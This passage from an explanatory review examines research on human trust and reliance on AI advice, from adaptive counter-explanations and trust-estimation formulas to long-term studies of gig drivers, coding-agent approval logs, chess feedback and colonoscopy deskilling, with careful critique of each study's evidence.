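By the formula above, the gap between how often people switched to right and wrong advice nearly doubled, from 16.5 to 31.8 points. These counter-explanations also reflected the model's reasoning more faithfully than GPT-4o's did, because people saw one only when some of that reasoning had led to the other answer. But if the model reached the same wrong answer all ten times, people saw no counter-explanation to warn them.

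### How strong is the evidence?

The results at very low and very high trust depend on few people. Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the analysis person by person, including only those with at least three relevant cases. The trends were similar, but most conditions had fewer than 10 people for under-reliance or over-reliance, and fewer than 5 for the sum of the two.

The comparison at each level of trust is also not fully randomised. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the help then affected people's trust. Suppose a good explanation raises someone's trust rating from 4 to 6. Their next decision no longer counts as low-trust, while a similar person without the explanation may stay at 4. The low-trust decisions in the two groups then come from different kinds of people or moments.

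Comparing all disagreements, regardless of how much the person trusted the assistant, avoids this problem. In that comparison, adaptive help improved results in nearly every setting, though the improvement was smaller for counter-explanations. The researchers did not test whether these overall differences were statistically significant.

Like the armour robot study, this study had no group that got the same amount of help at random moments. People may pay more attention to explanations they see only occasionally. It would also be useful to compare this system with one that gives counter-explanations when its own confidence is low, since that system could do so without asking about trust.

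The gains also apply only to disagreements. If lay people and the AI are right 67% and 71% of the time on two-option questions, and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 43% of questions. Suppose that 40% of those disagreements happen at very low or very high trust. Improving accuracy there by 9.4 points, as in the language model experiment, raises accuracy over all questions by only

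$$0.43 \times 0.40 \times 9.4 \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

Asking for a rating after every case seems to have had little effect on how people behaved. A group that gave no ratings had a similar switch rate (49.9%, compared with 48.6%) and similar accuracy.

The fixed thresholds are another weakness. A trust rating of 9 is reasonable for an AI that is far more accurate than its user, and prompting that user to doubt the AI could make their decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with what the AI can do.

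### Why the system could not guess people's trust

Few products could ask for a trust rating after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. They tested four simple formulas and a regression model, using 45 sessions to fit them and another 30 to test them. One formula keeps a running average of the AI's successes and failures:

$$\tau_t = r\,(2a_t - 1) + (1-r)\,\tau_{t-1}$$

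Here $\tau$ is the estimate of trust, $a_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $r$ sets how quickly new results replace old ones.

The last two columns of the table give F1 scores for spotting high and low trust. An F1 score combines the share of flagged moments that were correct with the share of real ones that the method found. A perfect score is 1.

| Basis of the estimate | Correlation with trust ratings | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
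|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five cases | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running average of the AI's results | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression model | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.5 could mean that half of the moments the system flags are mistakes and that it misses half of the real ones. A system this inaccurate would often give counter-explanations to people who already doubted it.

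The simple formulas probably failed because they leave out most of what makes people differ. Three of the four use only the AI's record, so they give the same trust estimate for any two people who saw the same sequence of successes and failures. But some people start out distrustful, and some react much more strongly to failures. None of the four uses what the person did with the advice. Adding that might help, but trust and reliance are often only loosely related.

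A better solution may be to ask users to rate their trust often at first and then only occasionally. Guo and Yang's Beta model predicted trust fairly accurately from ratings spaced this way.

Slow feedback would remain a problem, because all four formulas use whether the AI was right as an input, and a doctor may not find that out for weeks, if ever. Without feedback, people's trust would also depend more on their own impression of the AI, which may be wrong.

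### Predicting reliance instead of trust

A system that can predict what users will do may not need to estimate their trust. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) used such predictions to decide when to show an AI's confidence. Participants transcribed 60 images of distorted letters and numbers. For each image, they chose whether to type the characters themselves or leave it to the AI, which was good at some styles of image and bad at others.

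The system predicts how likely the person is to choose the AI if they see its confidence ($r_{\text{with}}$) and if they don't ($r_{\text{without}}$). It compares both predictions with the AI's chance of success, $p$, and shows the confidence figure if

$$|r_{\text{without}} - p| - |r_{\text{with}} - p| > k$$

where a higher threshold $k$ means fewer figures. In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of success. The system predicted that the person would choose it 66% of the time with the figure and 35% without. Showing the figure would shrink the gap from 50 points to 19, so the system showed it, and the person correctly chose the AI.

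Fukuchi and Yamada trained the model on data from 151 people, and it predicted their choices with up to 82% accuracy. They then tested the system on 52 new people. When figures appeared at random, people matched their choices to the AI's successes less well as the figures became rarer, but showing fewer figures made little difference when the system chose when to show them. This is fairly good evidence for selective cues, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two methods, since those who saw random figures came from the earlier data collection.

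The prediction could still be badly wrong. One person stopped using the AI after watching it fail three times in a row, but two images later the system predicted a 96% chance that they would choose it. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model had learned to associate a blue background with reliance and gave too little weight to what the person had just seen.

The target is also questionable. If the AI has a 60% chance of success and the person would be right 84% of the time, the person should never choose the AI. Choosing it 60% of the time, which the system treats as ideal, gives an accuracy of

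$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 84\% \approx 70\%$$

Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method ignores how capable the person is.

A system can also predict people's reliance by testing how they respond to wrong advice. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) had people solve logic puzzles about treating sick aliens in a timed 20-minute shift. The AI deliberately gave wrong advice on some puzzles, called probes. After two well-chosen probes, the system could predict with over 90% accuracy whether someone would be in the half of participants who over-relied more on later puzzles.

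The system then decided whether to show its advice before the person's first answer, after it, or not at all. For example, it was designed to withhold uncertain advice from people prone to over-reliance. These people became more accurate than similar people who got other patterns of help. Everyone else did about equally well with any pattern, apparently because they checked the advice anyway.

Probes work without trust ratings, but they require deliberate errors on questions with known answers. This would be dangerous with a real patient, so a hospital could instead use old cases with a confirmed diagnosis and tell staff in advance to expect drills.

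### Learning which help works

In the methods described so far, a designer decides what good reliance looks like. A system can also try several forms of help and learn which lead to right answers. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this separately for each user in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) learned from one group of people and applied the results to others. The table lists each method's state, action and reward.

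| Method | State: what it takes into account | Action: what it can choose | Reward: what it aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adjust for Trust* | The user's last trust rating | An argument for the AI's answer, one against it, or neither | None (fixed thresholds) |
| Fukuchi and Yamada | The image and the history of choices and cues | Show or hide the AI's confidence | None (a rule that keeps predicted reliance close to the AI's chance of success) |
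| Bhatt and colleagues | The current question | No help, an AI's answer or, in one task, other people's answers | A right answer now |
| Buçinca and colleagues | The topic, the user's knowledge and need for cognition, and whether the AI is right | No help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request | A right answer now, later learning, or both |

Bhatt and colleagues use a contextual bandit, a method that repeatedly chooses between options and learns from each result. The more successful version finds earlier questions similar to the new one and checks how often the person got them wrong with each kind of help. It usually picks the kind with the fewest errors, but sometimes tries one it has less data on. If someone has been right on 8 of 10 maths questions alone and 5 of 10 with a language model, the system will tend to hide the model's answers to maths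 questions.

In one experiment, 30 people identified animals in 100 images. The researchers had corrupted some of the images and some of the help, so that people needed the AI for deer and cats, other people's answers for horses and frogs, and no help for birds. A learned policy for choosing the help led to significantly fewer errors in the last ten images than any fixed form of help. But each condition had only five people, and the best help for each animal was the same for everyone, so a designer who knew the pattern could have written the rule in advance.

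The other experiment had no such built-in pattern. Fifty people answered 60 questions on biology, computer science, foreign policy and maths, with or without answers from an older language model. The learned policy did better than having people work alone, but on average no better than always showing them the model's answers, because most people benefited from seeing them. The system did learn to hide the answers to maths questions from some people who were good at maths.

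A bandit algorithm cannot represent how help changes the person receiving it. Srinivasan and Thomason object to this because seeing a form of help affects trust, which then affects how people use that help later. An exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues supports this concern. People who had always seen the AI's advice before giving their first answer later used the AI differently from people who had seen a mixture of forms of help.

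Learning which explanations to show can also improve decisions. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict incomes or reoffending with an AI's advice. For each fact about the person being assessed, GPT-4 wrote a reason supporting the AI's prediction. Showing all the reasons, either at once or one after another, did not make people significantly more accurate than showing none. The team then trained a model of how reasons affected people's decisions and used it to choose which ones to show. People then saw fewer reasons, made more accurate decisions and over-relied on the AI less than with the other ways of presenting them.

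### Planning for accuracy or learning

Buçinca and colleagues used a choice between two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as someone obese who wants to become more flexible. They first gave 142 people different kinds of help at random, then estimated the value $Q$ of giving help $a$ in state $s$ by repeatedly applying

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

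Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The system then gives the help with the highest value. This is offline reinforcement learning because the system learns from existing records instead of experimenting on its users.

For the policy aimed at accuracy, $\gamma$ is 0, so the system optimizes only for the current question, much like a bandit algorithm. The data are also limited, because 142 people made 24 decisions each, which averages about 13 decisions for each combination of the 64 states and four kinds of help. That is too few to identify the best help reliably in any single state, though broad patterns across states are more dependable.

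In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy worked better than always giving a recommendation with an explanation. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

However, the system had information about whether the AI's recommendation was right, and the policy worked largely by withholding help when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that having this information is unrealistic. With only two options, a system that had it could replace any wrong recommendation with the right one. A real system would have only an estimate of its accuracy, and the experiments do not show how much of the benefit would remain.

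A news article from Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, is more flattering. It reports that the system accounts for "how confident the AI model is" and improved performance more than any other type of AI support in use today. The experiments compared it with only three alternatives: constant recommendations with explanations, constant explanations alone, and random help.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the policy aimed at learning than with the one aimed at accuracy, but the second experiment found no such difference. Neither experiment showed that people learned more with the learning policy than with constant recommendations with explanations.

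Many people with a low need for cognition got almost no help when they had to request it. They clicked to see the advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also over-relied on the AI more. People can therefore over-rely on an AI even while thinking about its explanations, if they find a misleading one plausible.

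The system's state did not include trust, and trust did not consistently increase when adaptive help was beneficial. In the first experiment, compared with always getting recommendations, people with a high need for cognition trusted the AI more under the accuracy policy, and people with a low need for cognition trusted it more under the learning policy. In the larger second experiment, accuracy differed significantly between policies, but trust did not.

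## What happens to trust and reliance over weeks and months of use?

Most experiments on trust in AI last a single session, often less than an hour, which is too short to show several effects of long use. For example, a dispatcher who plans truck routes with an AI for two years gets into the habit of accepting its plans. The dispatcher also rarely plans a route by hand any more, and may get worse at it. Updates change the software, so what the dispatcher learned about an old version may no longer apply. Mistakes also matter more than in an experiment, where a bad answer usually costs a few cents, because a bad plan can keep a driver out past midnight.

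### Repeated decisions

Patricia Kahr and colleagues first studied trust over many decisions made in a short time. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from a simulated AI. The experiment varied the AI's accuracy and the form of assistance, with either human-like or more abstract explanations. Reported trust in the accurate AI rose over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations increased trust only when the AI was accurate.

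*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr et al., 2024) reports the same pattern for reliance, and a replication gave comparable results. Trust in earlier cases also predicted reliance in later ones, and earlier reliance predicted later trust. Kahr and colleagues interpret this as trust and reliance influencing each other, but stable differences between people could produce the same correlations.

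Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, adds an experiment in which people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks. The AI's performance, its framing and the task's uncertainty varied. Across the dissertation's studies, people became more tolerant of errors as they got used to an AI. Some early experiences also anchored their behaviour, leading to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. The Beta model cannot represent this anchoring because it does not account for the order of successes and failures.

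### Two weeks with gig drivers

Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, compared forms of assistance during real work. They recruited 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food and shopping through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. A tool recommended when to drive and estimated the earnings. Drivers used it on seven days within two weeks and were free to ignore it.

Each driver saw one of four versions. The hedged version described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, while the other three used "you". Trust scores are out of 5, and the last two columns are statistical estimates for drivers who had been disappointed by their earnings.

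| How the tool presented total earnings | Trust before use | Trust after seven days | Chance of continuing to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure for the week | 3.34 | 3.59 | 32% |
| One figure for each day | 3.63 | 3.27 | 60% |
| A range for the week | 4.18 | 3.52 | 50% |
| A range for the week, hedged | 3.37 | 3.21 | 59% |

Before anyone had used the tool, drivers who saw a plain range trusted it significantly more than those who saw one weekly figure. After seven days of use, trust did not differ significantly between any versions. Researchers who measured trust only at the first screen would have concluded that ranges build trust. However, 18 of the 51 drivers had dropped out by the end, and if the distrustful ones left, trust would vary less among the remaining drivers than in the original groups.

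Drivers were more likely to keep relying on the tool with daily figures or hedged ranges than with one weekly figure, even though they did not trust it more. Chen and colleagues conclude that both finer detail and hedging made people more willing to rely on the tool. The data do not support this for hedging, because the two versions with ranges differed only in wording and reliance did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.49). Hedging did lower trust. The result for daily figures is also weak (p = 0.037), because the team made six such comparisons.

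The measure of reliance could also misclassify drivers. They counted as no longer relying on the tool if they planned to use it less, paused, or did not complete the next day's survey, so someone who followed the schedule perfectly but ignored the survey email would count as having stopped.

Drivers' continued reliance on the tool depended more clearly on results than on presentation. When drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted, they were 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it, at the same level of trust. Trust made no significant difference to whether they kept relying on it.

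### When the system or the user changes

Kahr and colleagues also interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), they report that the experts came to trust the system despite knowing its flaws. But frequent attempts to improve it disrupted this trust, because the changes made the system harder to understand and control.

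People can reasonably lose some trust in a system after an update until they know what has changed. The Beta model shows the opposite danger, that trust can stay too high after an update makes the system worse. After 100 consecutive successes, the invented user's trust is 0.96. If an update then makes the system right only 60% of the time, the model predicts that their trust will still be above 0.60 after 80 further decisions. Trust adjusts slowly because the earlier successes still count, which also keeps it stable when the system doesn't change.

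The logistics experts sometimes overrode correct plans to protect their colleagues' well-being. A simple measure would count this as under-reliance, even though a plan that is correct by the system's criteria can still be bad for a driver who has already worked three late nights. Laboratory tasks with an answer key rarely include such conflicts.

All the experts used the same system, so the interviews cannot show whether another form of assistance, such as a note explaining each update, would have preserved their trust.

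Surveys can put numbers on such changes, but they can be hard to interpret. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96% of respondents. They rated AI on scales from 1 to 8:

| | First survey (21 people) | Second survey (36 people) | Third survey (23 people) |
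|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Data safety | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Hümmer and colleagues conclude that trust became more differentiated, as people grew more confident in AI's reliability and more cautious about their data. But the averages for these two measures began 1.8 points apart and ended equal. People did distinguish between uses of AI. In the last survey, 70% said using it at work was not cheating and 70% said using it for a thesis was, but these figures were already 57% and 67% in the first survey.

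The changes are also small relative to the uncertainty from such small samples. If we treat the surveys as separate groups, a rough 95% confidence interval for the rise in reliability runs from about 0 to 1.6 points, and the fall in data safety could easily be due to chance. Some people left between surveys and others joined, so the later averages partly describe different people. Participants used whichever AI tools they liked, and the study did not vary the form of assistance, so it cannot separate the effects of experience, better products and new respondents, or show which form of help led to better-calibrated trust.

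### Why coding agents get more approvals and more interruptions

Usage logs can reveal changes that surveys miss. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code. By default, the agent asks users to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

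As people give the agent more freedom, they also stop it more often, because with automatic approval they have to interrupt to stop a mistake in progress. A user who approves every action can prevent a mistake by saying no, so they rarely need to interrupt.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect would have to be. If the switch to automatic approval explained the whole rise, users would interrupt about 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval:

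$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 21\% = 5\% \qquad 0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 21\% = 9\%$$

(This assumes that both kinds of session have about the same number of turns.) The gap is large enough that other causes probably contributed. Experienced users may be better at noticing when the agent goes wrong. They may also give it harder tasks, on which Anthropic found more interruptions.

Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust" and the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations are plausible, but the logs contain no trust ratings, and some users may have just tired of clicking. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approved 93% of the agent's requests. This could mean that nearly all the actions were fine, or that people had stopped reading the requests.

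More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision, either. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. A fair test of supervision would also count the mistakes users failed to stop.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Part of the trend may reflect which people keep using the agent this much, rather than changes in each person's behavior. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give its agent more freedom.

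The agent's behaviour may affect how often people step in. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Because users chose their own approval settings and Anthropic did not randomly vary how often the agent asked questions, the data cannot show whether automatic approval or frequent questions make people better supervisors.

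### Checking everyday chatbots

People who use ordinary chatbots can check an answer only after they receive it. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students and daily users. About two-thirds agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. When asked what they always check, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas.

People who trusted chatbots more did not report checking less (a correlation of 0.01). This seems to conflict with Muir and Moray's finding that operators monitored automation less as they trusted it more. One explanation is that checking depends more on the stakes than on trust. By the earlier formula for the value of checking, someone who thinks a chatbot is right 95% of the time should still check a figure if a mistake would be serious and a search takes ten seconds.

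The result is less robust than Pyae suggests. Five people each gave the same answer to every question, which tends to make any two answers look positively related. Without these five, the correlation between trust and checking is −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so trusting users may check somewhat less. People may also overstate how much they check.

Pyae surveyed each person only once and did not compare chatbot designs, so the results cannot show whether checking declines over months of use or whether a design with clearer sources would prevent a decline.

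### Learning from AI feedback

Long use may also change what people can do without AI. Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment could only detect such a change if it appeared within about half an hour. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) used records covering a much longer period from Lichess, a free chess website. After a game, players there can ask a very strong chess program to rate every move and show better ones.

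Riedl and Bogert used more than five years of data on 52,251 chess players, but they followed each player for at most 50 games against bots, which took an average of 53 days. Players asked for feedback on about 21% of the games they won and 11% of those they lost.

Each earlier AI analysis of a loss was associated with a 0.05-point rise in the accuracy of a player's moves, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each analysis of a win with a fall of the same size. After Riedl and Bogert corrected for who chooses to seek feedback, both effects were about zero. They conclude that motivated players improved through their own effort and would have learned just as much without the AI.

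That conclusion depends on a questionable correction, which requires a factor that affects whether a player uses the feedback but is otherwise unrelated to how much they improve. The correction uses two factors. The first is whether the player had ever tried the feature before, but motivated players probably try it sooner, so this factor doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation. The second, how many games other people analysed that day, is more convincing.

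The uncorrected effect is tiny. Ten analysed losses correspond to an accuracy gain of half a point, while accuracy typically varies by about 6.5 points from game to game.

Feedback may also make people play more alike. Players who had used more feedback were more likely to repeat their recent openings. The variety of openings across the site fell slightly after updates related to the analysis feature, but rose after other updates.

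Riedl and Bogert did not vary the form of the feedback or measure trust, so their study cannot show whether hints would teach more than a list of best moves, or whether players who trusted the program learned differently.

### Doctors working without AI

In a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, four Polish centres began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021, then randomly assigned each examination to be done with or without it. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The same 19 doctors, who had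 each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed all of these examinations.

| | Before the centres introduced AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The fall is worrying, but there are several reasons to doubt that AI caused it.

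The random assignment only decided which of the later examinations used AI, so the earlier patients may have differed from the later ones. Age and sex do not seem to explain the fall, since the odds ratio is 0.73 from the raw counts and 0.69, a slightly larger drop, from a regression that included them. Other differences, such as the reasons for the examinations, could still matter.

The doctors may also have been busier in the second period. If about half of the examinations in that period used AI, the centres did roughly 1,300 in total, compared with 795 in the first period, which was about as long. Doctors with less time for each patient might find fewer adenomas.

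The confidence interval may also be too narrow. It matches the one we get by treating all 1,443 examinations as independent, although only 19 doctors carried them out. If a few doctors changed a lot, or did a larger share of the later examinations, the true uncertainty is greater. A comparison with centres that never introduced AI, over the same months, would address many of these doubts.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since a few months seems a short time to lose one built up over 2,000 examinations. They may have got used to the AI pointing out polyps, searched the screen less carefully when it flagged nothing, and kept this habit when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few days without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining.

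Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, calls the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", which is closer than "deskilling" to what they measured. Trainees could be affected differently, because they might never develop the skill.

The study compared periods before and after doctors used AI, not different forms of assistance. It therefore cannot show whether the fall would have been smaller if, for example, the AI had marked polyps only after the doctor had searched alone.

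### Assistance that preserves judgement

Measures of trust and reliance can miss a loss of skill. A doctor might accept all of an AI's good advice and reject all its bad advice, yet slowly become worse at diagnosing patients without it. De Jong therefore argues that researchers also need to study whether people keep the ability to reason independently.

Good results with AI are weak evidence of this capacity. De Jong cites an experiment in which a language model improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their accuracy. In another, giving physicians access to a language model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though the model outperformed them.

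Cognitive forcing could help, since a person who has to answer before the AI does keeps practising. But de Jong raises the possibility that people may come to depend on the prompts and lose the habit of thinking critically without them. To find out, researchers would have to test people without the AI or the prompts.

The right amount of forcing probably changes with experience. A novice may need the system to withhold its advice while they learn, whereas an expert who can already judge the advice may find the delay tedious. A system that adapts to this difference has to assess the professional's competence, and de Jong asks who should make that assessment. Employers who measure staff by speed may prefer a rival product with no delay.

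These are mostly open questions, because de Jong's paper reports no new experiment. A trial could randomly assign doctors to spend several months seeing AI advice immediately, seeing it after giving their own answer, or working without it. Regular tests without AI would show whether either form of assistance weakened their judgement, and a final period without AI would show how quickly it recovered.
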